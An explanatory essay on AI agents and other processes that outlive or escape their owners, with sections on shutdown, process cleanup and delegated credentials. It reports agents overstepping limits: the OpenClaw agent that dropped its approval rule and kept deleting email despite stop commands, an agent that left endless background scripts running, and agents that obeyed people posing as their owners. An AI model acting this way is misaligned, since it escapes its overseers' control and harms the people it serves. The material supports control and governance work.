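# Autonomous processes that outlive or escape their principals

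## How a running process loses its owner

Software can keep acting after the person or organisation it acts for has left, died, dissolved or lost control of it. In a typical example, an employee builds an AI agent that orders equipment and gives it its own keys to the purchasing system. When she leaves the company, the IT department closes her account but nobody revokes the agent's keys, so it goes on ordering. In a hypothetical version from 1Kosmos, a seller of identity software, the agent orders 500 laptops three months after the employee leaves, and the company first learns of the agent when the supplier calls to confirm the $340,000 purchase. Well-documented real losses of this kind are hard to find, but security firms are familiar with the gap that would allow them. Obsidian Security, another vendor, describes offboarding that covers the leaver's own account but misses the agent's credentials,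 which stay valid while no one receives the agent's alerts.

### Terms

A *process* is any running program that acts without a person approving each step. A script that copies files every night is one. So is an *AI agent*, in which an AI model plans, acts through tools such as email or a command line, observes the result and repeats. A *sub-agent* is an agent that another agent starts and gives part of a task. The *principal* is the person or organisation that a process runs for and that others expect to answer for it.

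A *credential* is a key, token or certificate that lets a process use a system. The *ownership chain* is the set of recorded links from a process, through whatever started it, to a principal. In the office example, the chain runs from the agent to the employee to the company. It breaks in the middle when the employee leaves. The company is still the principal, since it will have to pay for the laptops, but it has no record showing that it is.

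People who run agents more often speak of an owner than a principal. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) defines the owner as the human operator who first configures the agent, has administrative control over it and can change or revoke its permissions. An employee can be the owner in this sense while her company is the principal. When she leaves, the company may be responsible for an agent it doesn't know how to operate.

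Delegation lengthens the chain between a process and its owner and makes it harder to trace. An agent can pass a task to a second agent that runs under its own credentials (Pogorelec, 2026, *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*). The first agent then receives output that depended on the second agent's permissions, without being granted those permissions itself. Someone who later traces the result through access records will find the second agent and its owner, who may never have known about the request.

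### Orphaned and escaped processes

An *orphaned process* is still running although its principal is gone, unreachable or unaware of it. An *escaped process* has a principal who still exists but can no longer direct or stop it. The equipment agent is an orphan because nobody knows to switch it off, although anyone with the right access could do so in a minute.

An owner can also lose control of a process while present and trying to stop it, as happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta. She had connected an agent to her inbox and told it to seek her approval before acting. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that links an AI model to messaging, memory and scheduling. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent lost that instruction during context compaction, the step in which agent software condenses a long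 history to fit the model's limited working memory. It set about deleting her email and continued despite repeated commands to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and stopped it there. Sources differ on the damage. The database describes an attempt to delete emails, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds.

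Someone has to find an orphaned process and take responsibility for it, while an escaped process has to be stopped by a method that does not depend on it following instructions. Either condition can lead to the other. A principal who cannot stop a process may abandon it, and an administrator who discovers an orphan may find that its off switch no longer works.

### Ways of losing an owner

An owner's departure leaves the clearest trace because the employer records the date, and software can act on that record. In Microsoft's identity system, each agent identity can have a sponsor, a person responsible for its lifecycle and access. When the sponsor leaves or changes jobs, an automatic workflow can notify the sponsor's manager and any co-sponsors, or transfer the sponsorship to the manager. The transfer works only if someone has recorded a sponsor for that agent.

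When an owner leaves, what happens to the process depends on whose credentials it uses. Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* warns that automated office routines without a valid owner can fail if their connections belong to the leaver's account. Dodds (2026), in *When an engineer quits, their AI workflows break or keep running*, describes both outcomes for AI workflows: some stop working when the engineer leaves, and others keep running on the engineer's keys. The second outcome is more dangerous and also harder to notice, because a broken workflow causes a nuisance that prompts somebody to look at it, while one that keeps running does not.

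Reorganisation also leaves a trace, but a weaker one. The former owner still works for the company and still has an account, so a check for closed accounts will miss the agent. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* treats a change of role like a departure and requires that accountability transfer without interruption. Mergers are harder because the buyer inherits every script, automation and credential that the acquired firm built up over years, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Layoff Aftershock No One Talks About* points out. The date of the merger is known, but it does not identify which scripts have lost the only person who understood them.

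A project's cancellation may be recorded only in a budget or the minutes of a meeting. *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026) covers a report in which over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. In an illustrative timeline from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud security, an agent's task ends on day 10, the employee responsible for it leaves on day 30, and the agent reads customer data on day 45. A company that checks only for departures would have caught this agent on day 30, after it had held access for twenty days without a purpose.

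No clear moment marks when an owner forgets an agent, so the nearest signal is idleness. Pogorelec reports an analysis by the security firm Arrakis of thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over twelve weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180. The sample covers only one vendor's customers, and idleness is an ambiguous measure. An agent that prepares a quarterly report will look abandoned at 60 days even if it is working properly, while the equipment agent will never look idle because it keeps placing orders. The owner of an idle agent may also still be keeping track of it. The figures therefore show how much unused access companies leave in place, but only suggest how much of it has been forgotten. A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) comes closer to measuring what has been forgotten, with 82% of enterprises reporting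 agents they had not known about.

A principal can also be unaware of a process from the start. Shapira and colleagues gave OpenClaw agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and command lines, and invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. One researcher, who was not the owner, asked an agent called Ash to watch its files until nothing had changed. Ash checked for about three minutes and correctly stopped. The researcher then asked it to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor that file for staleness. Ash started two background scripts, each an endless loop, and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what ten such requests would do, Ash replied that they would waste resources and that the scripts would be difficult to kill later, but it left both scripts running. The server's owner had requested none of this but would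 be responsible for both scripts.

Death and lost keys are the hardest causes to detect, at least outside employment. An employer will notice when a member of staff dies, but few computer systems check whether a private person has a death certificate. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) examines the extreme case, an AI agent on a blockchain, which is a ledger that thousands of independent computers maintain jointly so that no single operator can alter or halt it. Whoever holds the agent's secret key controls it. The key does not expire when its holder dies, and a dead owner's wallet looks the same as that of a living owner who is inactive. Losing the key has the same outward effect. Hu and Fangting group the two cases together, but the difference between them matters for a remedy. A dead owner's agent is orphaned, whereas an agent whose owner has lost the key has escaped,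 because that owner is alive, knows about the agent and would like to stop it.

Organisations can also die. When a company closes, it normally leaves an entry in a public register and often a liquidator whom creditors can contact. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, whose token-holding members vote on what its shared software does and how its funds are used, can end without any formal act if its members stop voting. Hu and Fangting count this as a third way for a principal to die unnoticed, since the software cannot distinguish a group that has dissolved from one that has nothing to decide this month.

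Seizure by a third party differs from the other cases because somebody is still giving the process orders. An intruder who steals the credentials, or the password that protects them, takes over a process that has then escaped its rightful principal, even though that principal may be watching. A system can look for unfamiliar logins or sudden changes to permissions, but an intruder with valid credentials looks like the owner in most of its records. A person can also take over an agent by talking to it. Shapira and colleagues documented agents that obeyed people other than their owners, and others that accepted a false identity as the owner's. When a court or the police seize a process, there is at least a written order with a name on it.

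### What keeps a process going

No matter what happened to its owner, a process needs four things to keep acting: a machine to run on, permission to act, money to pay for both, and something that triggers it. Every remedy removes at least one of them.

The machine may be a computer on a desk or a share of a rented server. Yue stopped the agent on the Mac mini that hosted it, which worked because it ran only on that machine and she could reach it. If the agent had started helpers on other machines, they would have kept running. A process on a blockchain can't be stopped this way because no single machine hosts it.

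A program's permission comes from its credentials. Revoking them leaves the program running but shuts it out of the systems it was using, which is often enough. In the Arrakis data, 19% of agents used keys or tokens that were stored in their own configurations and never expired, so their access would last until someone revoked it.

Money is easy to overlook in a company because it usually arrives automatically. A central account covers the monthly bill for servers and AI models, and no one decides each month whether a particular agent should still be funded. A process that has to pay its own way stops when it runs out of money, though perhaps only for a time. Hu and Fangting point out that an on-chain agent freezes when its wallet cannot cover the next transaction and resumes whenever anyone adds funds, even decades later.

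The trigger is whatever sets the process to work, such as a schedule, an incoming message or a request from another program. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat" that by default prompts the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, and it also runs jobs at fixed times. These arrangements are meant to let an agent act with no person present, but in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues they often failed to fire, and people initiated most of what the agents did. A missing trigger is weak protection if strangers can supply one. About a quarter of the dormant agents in the Arrakis data would still start on a request from outside the company through an unsigned webhook, a web address that accepts requests without verifying who sent them. Those agents already had a machine, working credentials and a paid bill, so an outsider would need only the address to start them.

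A remedy may remove only one of the things that keep a process going. Killing a program and everything it started stops it for now, but a schedule may start it again the next morning, and deleting the schedule leaves the program's access keys working. Revoking the keys, or letting them expire, stops the damage sooner than most other measures, although the company may keep paying for a program that can no longer do anything.

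### The principal as monitor and corrector

Losing an owner matters mainly because a process cannot be trusted to carry on sensibly alone. Hu and Fangting give the most direct account of why. Their paper is a work of speculative design about a fictional 2035 technical standard for inheriting agents, but its argument comes from economics. In agency theory, one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal), and the agent's interests tend to drift away from the principal's. The principal responds by monitoring the agent, offering incentives and, if necessary, dismissing the agent. Hu and Fangting combine this with a model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who treat the instructions people give an AI system as an incomplete contract. No set of instructions covers every situation, so the principal has to stay present to notice where they have gone wrong and correct them.

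A process that loses its principal at first behaves as it did before. But nobody is monitoring or correcting it, so errors go undetected and compound. Hu and Fangting also predict that the process will change as suppliers replace the underlying AI model, the agent's memory fills with new material and the market rewards whatever behaviour brings in money, until the original objective no longer describes what the agent does. They support this with Spore.fun, a blockchain project in which agents hold their own wallets and produce successors, and in which the descendants' behaviour diverged. This is thin evidence for agents in general, and market selection mainly affects self-sovereign agents, which obtain and pay for their own computing.

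The argument doesn't depend on the prediction, because instructions become outdated even when the agent doesn't change. Suppose the company in the opening example freezes its spending or changes its supplier. The equipment agent keeps following the rules its builder wrote, even though they are now wrong and she would have changed them in an afternoon.

Liability depends on the principal as well. Hu and Fangting observe that the instruments now proposed for governing AI agents, including identifiers, oversight duties and liability rules, all presume a principal who persists, keeps watch and can be found. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay its own server costs and causes harm years after its owner's death. A search for the responsible person would find no one. Such a system lacks what they call addressability,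 a stable name or location through which others can identify it, communicate with it and impose consequences.

Most orphaned agents in companies still have an owner that a court can find. The company has only stopped monitoring them, and it can resume once it knows they exist. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies were considering systems in ordinary organisations when they listed accountability gaps among the risks of agentic AI. When the owner of an agent on a blockchain dies, the agent may keep running with no owner, no one a court can find and no one monitoring it. This combination is why the case attracts so much theory, although far fewer people will ever encounter it.

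A principal who is present can still fail to supervise an agent properly. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages. The exchange ran for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that AI models process, even though the owner was present throughout. One of the agents also set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely. In an earlier incident, the owner had mistakenly shut down an agent that seemed to be caught in an endless loop, when in fact a user had been prompting it every few messages.

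## Stopping a parent process and everything it started

Stopping an agent does not necessarily stop the programs it has started. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, an agent called Ash left two background scripts running in endless loops. If the server's owner had shut Ash down, the scripts would probably have continued, because most operating systems allow a process (the *child*) to outlive the one that started it (the *parent*). To stop a parent and everything it started, someone needs a record of which process started which, and that record has to be available after the parent has ended.

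### Orphans in Unix

In Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux and macOS, every process has a number and carries the number of its parent. When a parent ends, its children keep running, whether or not anyone still needs their work. The kernel, the core of the operating system, replaces their parent's number, usually with that of init, the first process to start when the machine boots. On most Linux machines, init is a program called systemd. Engineers call these children orphans and say that init adopts them. Init does very little for an orphan beyond collecting its exit status when it finishes, so that the kernel can clear its entry from the process table.

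Unix lets a process outlive its parent because some programs, such as a web server or a long calculation that someone starts before going home, have to survive the session that launched them. But once init adopts a process, the system no longer records its original parent. An administrator who finds the process later sees init listed as its parent, and must work out where it came from using its name, folder and start time.

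A parent process can place its children in a process group so that a single signal can later reach all of them, but a child can leave by starting its own group. A Linux control group is harder to leave because a child starts in its parent's group and normally needs special permission to move out. An administrator can therefore kill every process in the group at once. Both methods work only within one machine.

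### Orphans on other machines

In *Remote Procedure Call*, Nelson (1981) worked out four ways to deal with orphans scattered across a network. In a remote procedure call, a program on one machine runs a procedure on another as if it were local, and waits for the result. If the calling machine crashes, the other machine keeps running the procedure as an orphan, though nobody will collect the result. The crashed machine may then restart and repeat its call, so that the old and new copies run at the same time and interfere with each other. A single computer does not have this problem, because restarting it ends everything running on it. Nelson wanted a network to offer the same guarantee.

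His preferred treatment was extermination. Each machine keeps two lists in storage that survives a crash: the machines that have called it and the machines it has called. After a crash, it orders the machines it had called to abort their work for it, and they pass the order on to any machines they had called for the same work. The restarting machine then notifies its own callers that it crashed before resuming normal operation. The method adds almost no work in normal operation, since a machine usually has to update its lists only when it first calls, or is called by, another machine. However, recovery cannot finish while any machine that holds orphans is down or cut off from the network, so one broken machine can delay another's recovery indefinitely.

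Expiration avoids that dependence by giving every call a time limit. Each process that works on the call inherits the limit, whatever machine it runs on. Each machine periodically kills any process that has passed its limit, without contacting the others. The machines' clocks must agree to within a known margin, and a limit that is too short will kill work whose caller is alive and waiting. Nelson therefore recommended generous limits, with expiration as a fallback for when extermination fails.

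Reincarnation needs no synchronised clocks. A machine that cannot complete an extermination declares a new epoch and stamps it on all its messages. Any machine that receives a message from a later epoch than its own aborts all the work it is doing for other machines and starts stamping the new epoch on its own messages. This eventually kills the orphans, but they keep running until a message from the new epoch reaches their machine, and healthy work is aborted along with them. In Nelson's example, one of eight machines crashes and stays down while eleven calls are in progress. Reincarnation aborts all eleven calls, five of them needlessly.

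In gentle reincarnation, a machine that is notified of a new epoch first checks with the callers of its current work. Each caller checks with its own callers, and so on up to the origin of the call. The machine aborts only work whose caller does not respond. This saves the five healthy calls in Nelson's example, but it also causes unnecessary checks on three machines that had no orphans. In a large network, a failed call among three machines could eventually set off checks on thousands or millions of others, so Nelson ranked reincarnation below expiration.

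Nelson had not implemented extermination or expiration when he wrote, so he based his comparison on reasoning about the designs. He also considered letting orphans finish, so that the restarted parent could repeat its calls and adopt the results. He rejected this because the parent would have to save its state before every call, which seemed far too slow for calls that took less than a thousandth of a second. Saving state may be worthwhile for an AI agent whose sub-agents have each done an hour of useful work.

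### Owner references in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, stores ownership records on the children. It runs programs in units called pods. An object called a ReplicaSet keeps a chosen number of identical pods running, and each of those pods has an *owner reference* naming the ReplicaSet. Kubernetes sets most of these references automatically. The reference is stored on the child, so it remains after the owner is gone, and a cleanup program called the garbage collector can use it to find what the owner left behind.

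Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* describes three ways to delete an owner:

- In background deletion, the default, Kubernetes deletes the owner immediately and the garbage collector removes its dependents afterwards.
- In foreground deletion, Kubernetes marks the owner for deletion but keeps it visible while the collector deletes the dependents. The owner goes last.
- In orphan deletion, Kubernetes deletes the owner and deliberately leaves the dependents in place.

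Foreground deletion can remove an owner before all its dependents are gone, although it looks like the most thorough option. A dependent delays its owner's deletion only if it carries a particular flag and appears in the collector's cache, and the cache may lack objects created during the deletion. A child created then can therefore outlive its owner, and the collector has to find it later.

An object may also have created something that the garbage collector does not manage, such as storage at a cloud provider. Kubernetes handles this with *finalizers*, labels on an object that each represent an unfinished cleanup task. According to Kubernetes' *Finalizers*, when someone asks to delete an object that has finalizers, Kubernetes accepts the request, records the time and puts the object into a terminating state. The program responsible for each finalizer does its cleanup and then removes the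 label. Once no labels remain, Kubernetes deletes the object. In foreground and orphan deletion, Kubernetes adds a finalizer to the owner so that it deals with the dependents before deleting the owner.

If the program responsible for a finalizer has crashed or been uninstalled, the label stays and so does the object. An administrator can remove the label by hand, but the documentation advises against this unless the administrator understands its purpose and has done the cleanup some other way. When a machine is down, Nelson's extermination involves the same choice between waiting, perhaps forever, and proceeding even though something may still be running.

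### Supervision trees and structured concurrency

Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed in the 1980s for telephone exchanges, arranges a program as a tree of processes. Supervisor processes start, monitor and stop the worker processes or other supervisors below them. When a worker crashes, its supervisor can restart it. If crashes come too often within a set period, the supervisor stops all its children and then ends itself, leaving the supervisor above to handle the failure. In an orderly shutdown, a supervisor stops its children one at a time, in reverse of the order it started them. It signals each to finish and kills it if it takes too long. If the supervisor dies suddenly, a link between the processes carries an exit signal that normally ends the children too. Shutting down the tree will not stop a process that a programmer has started outside it.

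Software that automatically restarts crashed processes may also restart one that somebody stopped on purpose. In Erlang, the same supervisor both stops and restarts its child processes, so it does not restart a child that it has just shut down. Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code, its coding agent, describe a bug in which a user issued a stop command just as the software was restarting a background agent, and the restart silently undid the stop. Anthropic changed the restart so that it no longer overrides the command.

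*Structured concurrency*, which Python, Kotlin and Swift now support, is a stricter rule for starting tasks. Every task started inside a block of code belongs to that block, and the program cannot leave the block until all its tasks have ended. If one fails, the block typically cancels the others and waits for them to stop. Nobody needs to keep a separate list of child tasks, because the layout of the code determines which tasks belong together.

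The guarantee covers only tasks inside one running program. If the operating system kills the program, its internal tasks stop too, but a separate process it launched, such as a command-line tool, can become a Unix orphan. A task that does not respond to cancellation will keep the block open indefinitely, much as a finalizer can keep an object alive.

Some work is meant to outlast the window or session that launched it. In Anthropic's *agent view*, a screen for managing several Claude Code sessions, the sessions keep running after the user closes the view, so the user can leave and come back. Under structured concurrency, such a session would have to belong to a block that outlives the screen. A cleanup tool that killed everything without an open window would stop work the user still wanted.

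### Coding agents that leave processes behind

Coding agents are prone to the Unix problem because they start so many programs, including tests, local web servers and helpers that connect the model to tools. *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) collects reports that every sub-agent of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, left behind a tree of processes that Codex never cleaned up. One user with 64 GB of memory found 1,319 leftover Codex processes and 1,537 orphaned processes of Node, which runs JavaScript. Together they occupied about 37 GB of memory and another 40 GB of swap, the disk space a computer uses when memory runs short. In April 2026 a second user counted 791 leftover processes, and within days a third reported 213 pairs of them. In both cases, the processes took up more than 13 GB.

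Vaughan describes the 1,319 Codex processes as zombies, a term Unix programmers use more narrowly. A zombie has finished and remains only as an entry in the process table until its parent collects its exit status, so it uses almost no memory. An orphan is still running and can use as much memory as before.

Stopping an agent does not always stop the commands it started. *Terminal leaks runninng processes when canceled*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a simple test. The user asks Cursor's agent to run a command that does nothing for 300 seconds, checks that the command is running as a child of Cursor, and stops the agent. The command keeps running, now as a child of systemd. The user suggests that Cursor should have put the command in its own control group, which would have let the editor kill the command and anything it had started.

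Such orphans can run for a long time before anyone notices them. In *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, a user found four software tests that an agent had started in an earlier session. They had been running for between 19 and more than 25 hours, each using about one processor core. Cursor's terminal panel did not show them, and the user traced them through the system's process list.

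When one product runs inside another, it can also be unclear which is responsible for cleaning up processes. *Claude Code 2.1.29 failing to terminate spawned instances in Cursor Terminal* describes a new process appearing each time Claude Code called a sub-agent inside Cursor's terminal. A forum reply said that if Claude Code worked properly in the computer's own terminal, the fault was in how Cursor's terminal managed processes. It recommended using the computer's terminal until Cursor had a fix.

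These are individual bug reports, so they show that the failure happens but not how often. The reported harm is wasted memory and processor time. Most of the processes left running were tests and helper programs rather than agents that could plan further actions. A surviving sub-agent with working credentials could also keep sending messages or changing files.

### Recursive shutdown, lifespans and caps

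*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a case in which the surviving children are themselves agents. Someone terminates a supervisor agent, but its sub-agents continue running, invisible and ungoverned. Reid and colleagues attribute this to gaps in how an organisation identifies its agents and manages their lifecycles. They propose three controls but give no measurements of how well they work.

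In recursive shutdown, an orchestrator (an agent that divides a task among other agents) signals its sub-agents to shut down whenever it shuts down itself. The source cited for this is *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. The idea resembles Nelson's extermination, but Nelson's machines store their lists of what they started where a crash cannot erase them. If an orchestrator crashes before sending the signal, all its sub-agents keep running unless another program has kept a list of them.

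With a bounded lifespan, each agent shuts down at a preset time even if no signal reaches it, as in Nelson's expiration. Something outside the agent's own code should also enforce the limit, since a stuck agent may never reach the line that checks the time.

Population and resource caps limit the consequences if the other controls fail. The platform caps how many sub-agents can run at once, how often they can call outside services and how much computing they can use. Orphans count towards these caps, so a leak like the one in Codex would eventually prevent new sub-agents from starting and prompt somebody to investigate. Without a cap, the leak can grow until the machine runs out of memory. Caps do not identify orphans or stop those already running within the limit.

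Reid and colleagues also note that when someone withdraws a permission during a long task, the change has to interrupt agents that are already working. A sub-agent that missed the stop signal will keep its access if agents check their permissions only at the start. Checking before every sensitive action allows the withdrawal to limit what that sub-agent can do while it keeps running.

### An example with 84 descendants

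Suppose an orchestrator starts 4 sub-agents, each of these starts 4, and each of those starts 4 more. The orchestrator then has 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 descendants. Someone stops it, and every agent that receives the stop signal relays it to its own children before shutting down. Assume that:

- each hop from parent to child fails 2% of the time, independently of the others;
- an agent that misses the signal keeps running and relays nothing;
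- every agent that receives the signal does stop;
- nobody retries, and no agent starts new children in the meantime.

An agent three levels down stops only if three hops in a row succeed, which has a probability of 0.98³, or about 94%. Adding up the three levels gives the expected number of survivors:

4 × (1 − 0.98) + 16 × (1 − 0.98²) + 64 × (1 − 0.98³) ≈ 0.08 + 0.63 + 3.76 ≈ 4.5

If a central register lists all 84 agents and signals each one directly, with the same failure rate, the expected number is 84 × 0.02, or about 1.7.

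Both methods have the same chance of stopping every agent, about 18% (0.98⁸⁴), because each needs 84 signals to succeed. A failed signal from the register leaves one agent running, but a failure on the relay's first hop leaves 21 running: the sub-agent that missed the signal, its 4 children and its 16 grandchildren.

Changing the assumptions can matter more than the choice between the methods:

| Arrangement | Expected survivors out of 84 |
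|---|---|
| Relay from parent to child | 4.5 |
| Register signals each agent directly | 1.7 |
| Relay, with one retry for each failed hop | 0.09 |
| Register, with one retry for each failed signal | 0.03 |
| Register that is missing 3 of the agents | 4.6 |
| Relay, when the orchestrator crashes before sending any signal | 84 |

One retry reduces the number of survivors far more than replacing the relay with a register does, provided that the second attempt fails independently of the first. That assumption is reasonable for a lost message, but a retry to a machine that is cut off from the network will probably fail for the same reason as the first attempt. The register's advantage depends on its being complete, and a register missing only 3 of the 84 agents does slightly worse than the relay.

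A register is also a single point of failure. Anthropic fixed a bug in Claude Code that permanently disabled the cleanup of orphans if the list of background agents was briefly corrupted. In another bug, an unclean shutdown left a damaged record, which caused the program that managed background agents on Linux to kill itself and every running agent about every 50 seconds.

Register entries can also go out of date. Operating systems reuse process numbers, so anyone relying on a register that identifies agents by number alone could stop an unrelated program that has since received the same number. Anthropic fixed a related fault in which a crash left behind a lock file with an old process number, and background agents could not restart because the operating system had given that number to another process. Reid and colleagues recommend lasting identifiers that distinguish even otherwise identical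 agents.

### Children on another company's system

The calculation assumes that whoever sends the stop signal has the authority to stop every agent that receives it. Even within a single system, Kubernetes divides objects into namespaces, which often separate teams, and does not allow an object in one namespace to own an object in another. If someone sets up such ownership anyway, Kubernetes treats the owner as absent and may delete the dependent object. But if an object that belongs to the whole system lists an owner inside one namespace, the garbage collector cannot remove the dependent object.

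Companies have no common garbage collector unless they build one. Suppose one of the orchestrator's 4 sub-agents runs on a supplier's system, along with its 20 descendants. The customer can close the connection, revoke any credentials it provided and ask the supplier to cancel the work, but it cannot kill the processes itself. Its register will list only the agents that the supplier has disclosed. If the supplier does nothing, all 21 keep running. At the same 2% failure rate, about 24 processes then survive in total with the relay and about 22 with the register, so better signalling on the customer's side makes little difference.

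Reid and colleagues observe that when several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment, each governs only its own. Stopping the supplier's branch therefore depends on an advance agreement that the supplier will act on a cancellation and pass it on to any agents it has started. Reid and colleagues conclude that in an open environment without shared rules, no single operator can halt a failure spreading from system to system.

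Even a successful stop may come too late, because an agent can commit its principal before the signal arrives. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent that negotiates with a seller's agent for several days. Partway through, the buyer corrects the spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Shutting the agent down would not cancel the order, so the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

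## Recording who answers for an agent

A supplier that receives an order from another company's agent needs to know who will pay for it. The agent can name a principal, but anyone could build an agent that names somebody else's company. The buyer therefore has to attach a record of the authorisation that the supplier can check. The same record can later help the buyer work out which employee started the agent.

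### Agents that log in as people

The quickest way to give an agent access to a system is to lend it a person's login. The system's logs then show only the person, so an investigator cannot tell whether she or her agent deleted a file. In a reply to the US standards agency NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, compared this practice to giving another person your password. Members of the group that wrote the reply had seen AI assistants at private equity firms use people's logins to access document and email systems.

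In NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, Fisher and Galluzzo recommend giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, and binding them to the person or system that operates it. A company can require its staff to do this, but an online shop has little control over its customers' agents and may not be able to tell an agent from a customer if the two share a login.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends OAuth, a protocol that lets a program use a service on someone's behalf without access to her password. The standard distinguishes *impersonation*, in which the agent borrows a person's login and the receiving system can identify only the person, from *delegation*, in which the system can identify both the person and the agent acting for her.

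### A chain of three tokens

Suppose Alice wants quotes for 20 laptops. She authorises an orchestrator, which gives the search to a sub-agent, which contacts an outside supplier's agent. Alice's company runs an *authorization server*, which issues tokens. A token here is a short record that the server signs with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the server issued the record and that nobody has altered it since.

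1. Alice logs in and approves the orchestrator. The server issues a token with Alice as its subject, the orchestrator as its recipient and three permissions. An optional "may_act" entry can record that the orchestrator may act for her.
2. The orchestrator sends the server Alice's token and a second token that proves its own identity. The server checks both and issues a new token for use with the sub-agent. Alice is still the subject, but an "act" entry (for "actor") now identifies the orchestrator.
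3. The sub-agent sends the server the token it received, along with proof of its own identity. The server issues a token for use with the supplier's agent. It puts the sub-agent in the "act" entry and places the orchestrator in another "act" entry inside that one.

| Who presents the token | Who receives it | Subject | Actors | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Orchestrator | Alice | None | Read catalogue, request quotes, place orders |
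| Orchestrator | Sub-agent | Alice | Orchestrator | Read catalogue, request quotes |
| Sub-agent | Supplier's agent | Alice | Sub-agent, then orchestrator | Request quotes |

With readable values in place of the usual codes, the last token looks like this:

```
{
  "iss": "authorization server of Alice's company",
  "aud": "supplier's agent",
  "exp": "14:30 today",
  "sub": "Alice",
  "scope": "request-quotes",
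  "act": {
    "sub": "sub-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The "iss" entry gives the issuer, "aud" the audience, "exp" the expiry time and "sub" the subject. The actors are nested in order, from the current one on the outside to the earliest on the inside. If the sub-agent had not also sent the server proof of its own identity, it could have exchanged the token it received only for an impersonation token, which would not identify it as the actor.

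### How permissions narrow

In the example, each agent passes on fewer permissions than it received, so the sub-agent can ask for prices but cannot buy anything. The standard allows this narrowing but does not require it. An agent may request a particular set of permissions, and the authorization server decides what to grant. Jones and colleagues suggest restricting permissions and token lifetimes to limit abuse.

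A token grants every permission it lists at every service it lists, so a careless request can give an agent more access than it needs. An agent that needs to read the company's budget and place orders with a supplier should request two separate tokens, because a single token covering both would also let it try to place orders in the budget system.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of recent designs, separates choosing permissions from enforcing them. An AI model may choose which permissions a sub-agent needs, and cryptography can then prevent any later delegation from adding more. If the model chooses too many, the cryptography will enforce a limit that is too high.

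A list of permissions also leaves out amounts and combinations. One design in the survey, Bounded Agents, keeps a history and a budget for each session, so it can reject two actions that are acceptable separately but prohibited together. Sub-agents that share a budget can still overspend it. If two sub-agents share a limit of $10,000, each wants to spend $8,000, and both check the balance before either pays, they will both see enough money and together spend $16,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving each amount against the limit before issuing a single-use credential, so the second sub-agent's reservation would fail.

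### What the supplier can check

The supplier's agent can check that the buyer's server signed the token, that the token is meant for it and has not expired, and that the token permits a request for quotes. It can also see that the sub-agent is acting for Alice. These checks are useful only if the supplier has a reason to trust the buyer's server, and Jones and colleagues leave the companies involved to establish that trust.

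The supplier can do less with the orchestrator's entry. The standard describes earlier actors as "informational only" and forbids recipients from using them in access decisions, so a supplier that follows the standard cannot refuse a request because it distrusts a particular orchestrator. The server's statement is also the supplier's only evidence that the orchestrator took part.

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) propose stronger evidence in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. In the stricter versions of their scheme, each agent signs a proof of its own step, and each new token contains a cryptographic summary that links the step to those before it. If someone had kept the proofs, an auditor could then confirm who took part without relying entirely on the server. The scheme does not check whether the request is safe or sensible.

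In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues argue that an outsider should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for specific actions. They argue that existing login and authorisation methods can largely provide this. But permission to place orders does not prove that the person wanted a particular order. A sub-agent that had permission to buy but misread the person's request could order 500 laptops with a valid token.

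Payment systems can tie an authorisation to a specific purchase. According to *Provable Authority*, users of Google's Agent Payments Protocol authorise a purchase by signing a mandate that contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents of the transaction. Changing an order from 20 laptops to 500 changes the hash, so the mandate no longer matches the transaction. This protects Alice if she approved the details, but not if the mandate she signed already contained the agent's mistake.

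### After Alice leaves

Suppose Alice leaves the company and the IT department disables her account. The sub-agent's token still passes the signature check, because the signature proves only what the server recorded when it issued the token. The supplier's agent will accept the token until it expires, unless the agent checks with the server whether the token is still valid.

Cancelling Alice's original token may not cancel the others. Jones and colleagues treat each exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. Each company has to decide whether to pass a cancellation down the chain. An agent may also hold a *refresh token*, which lets it obtain new tokens while the user is away. If the server renews tokens without checking Alice's account, the agent can keep getting valid ones in her name after she has left.

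The supplier can still find the company, because the token identifies the server that issued it. But inside the company, the record leads to a closed account rather than to someone who can explain or correct the agent.

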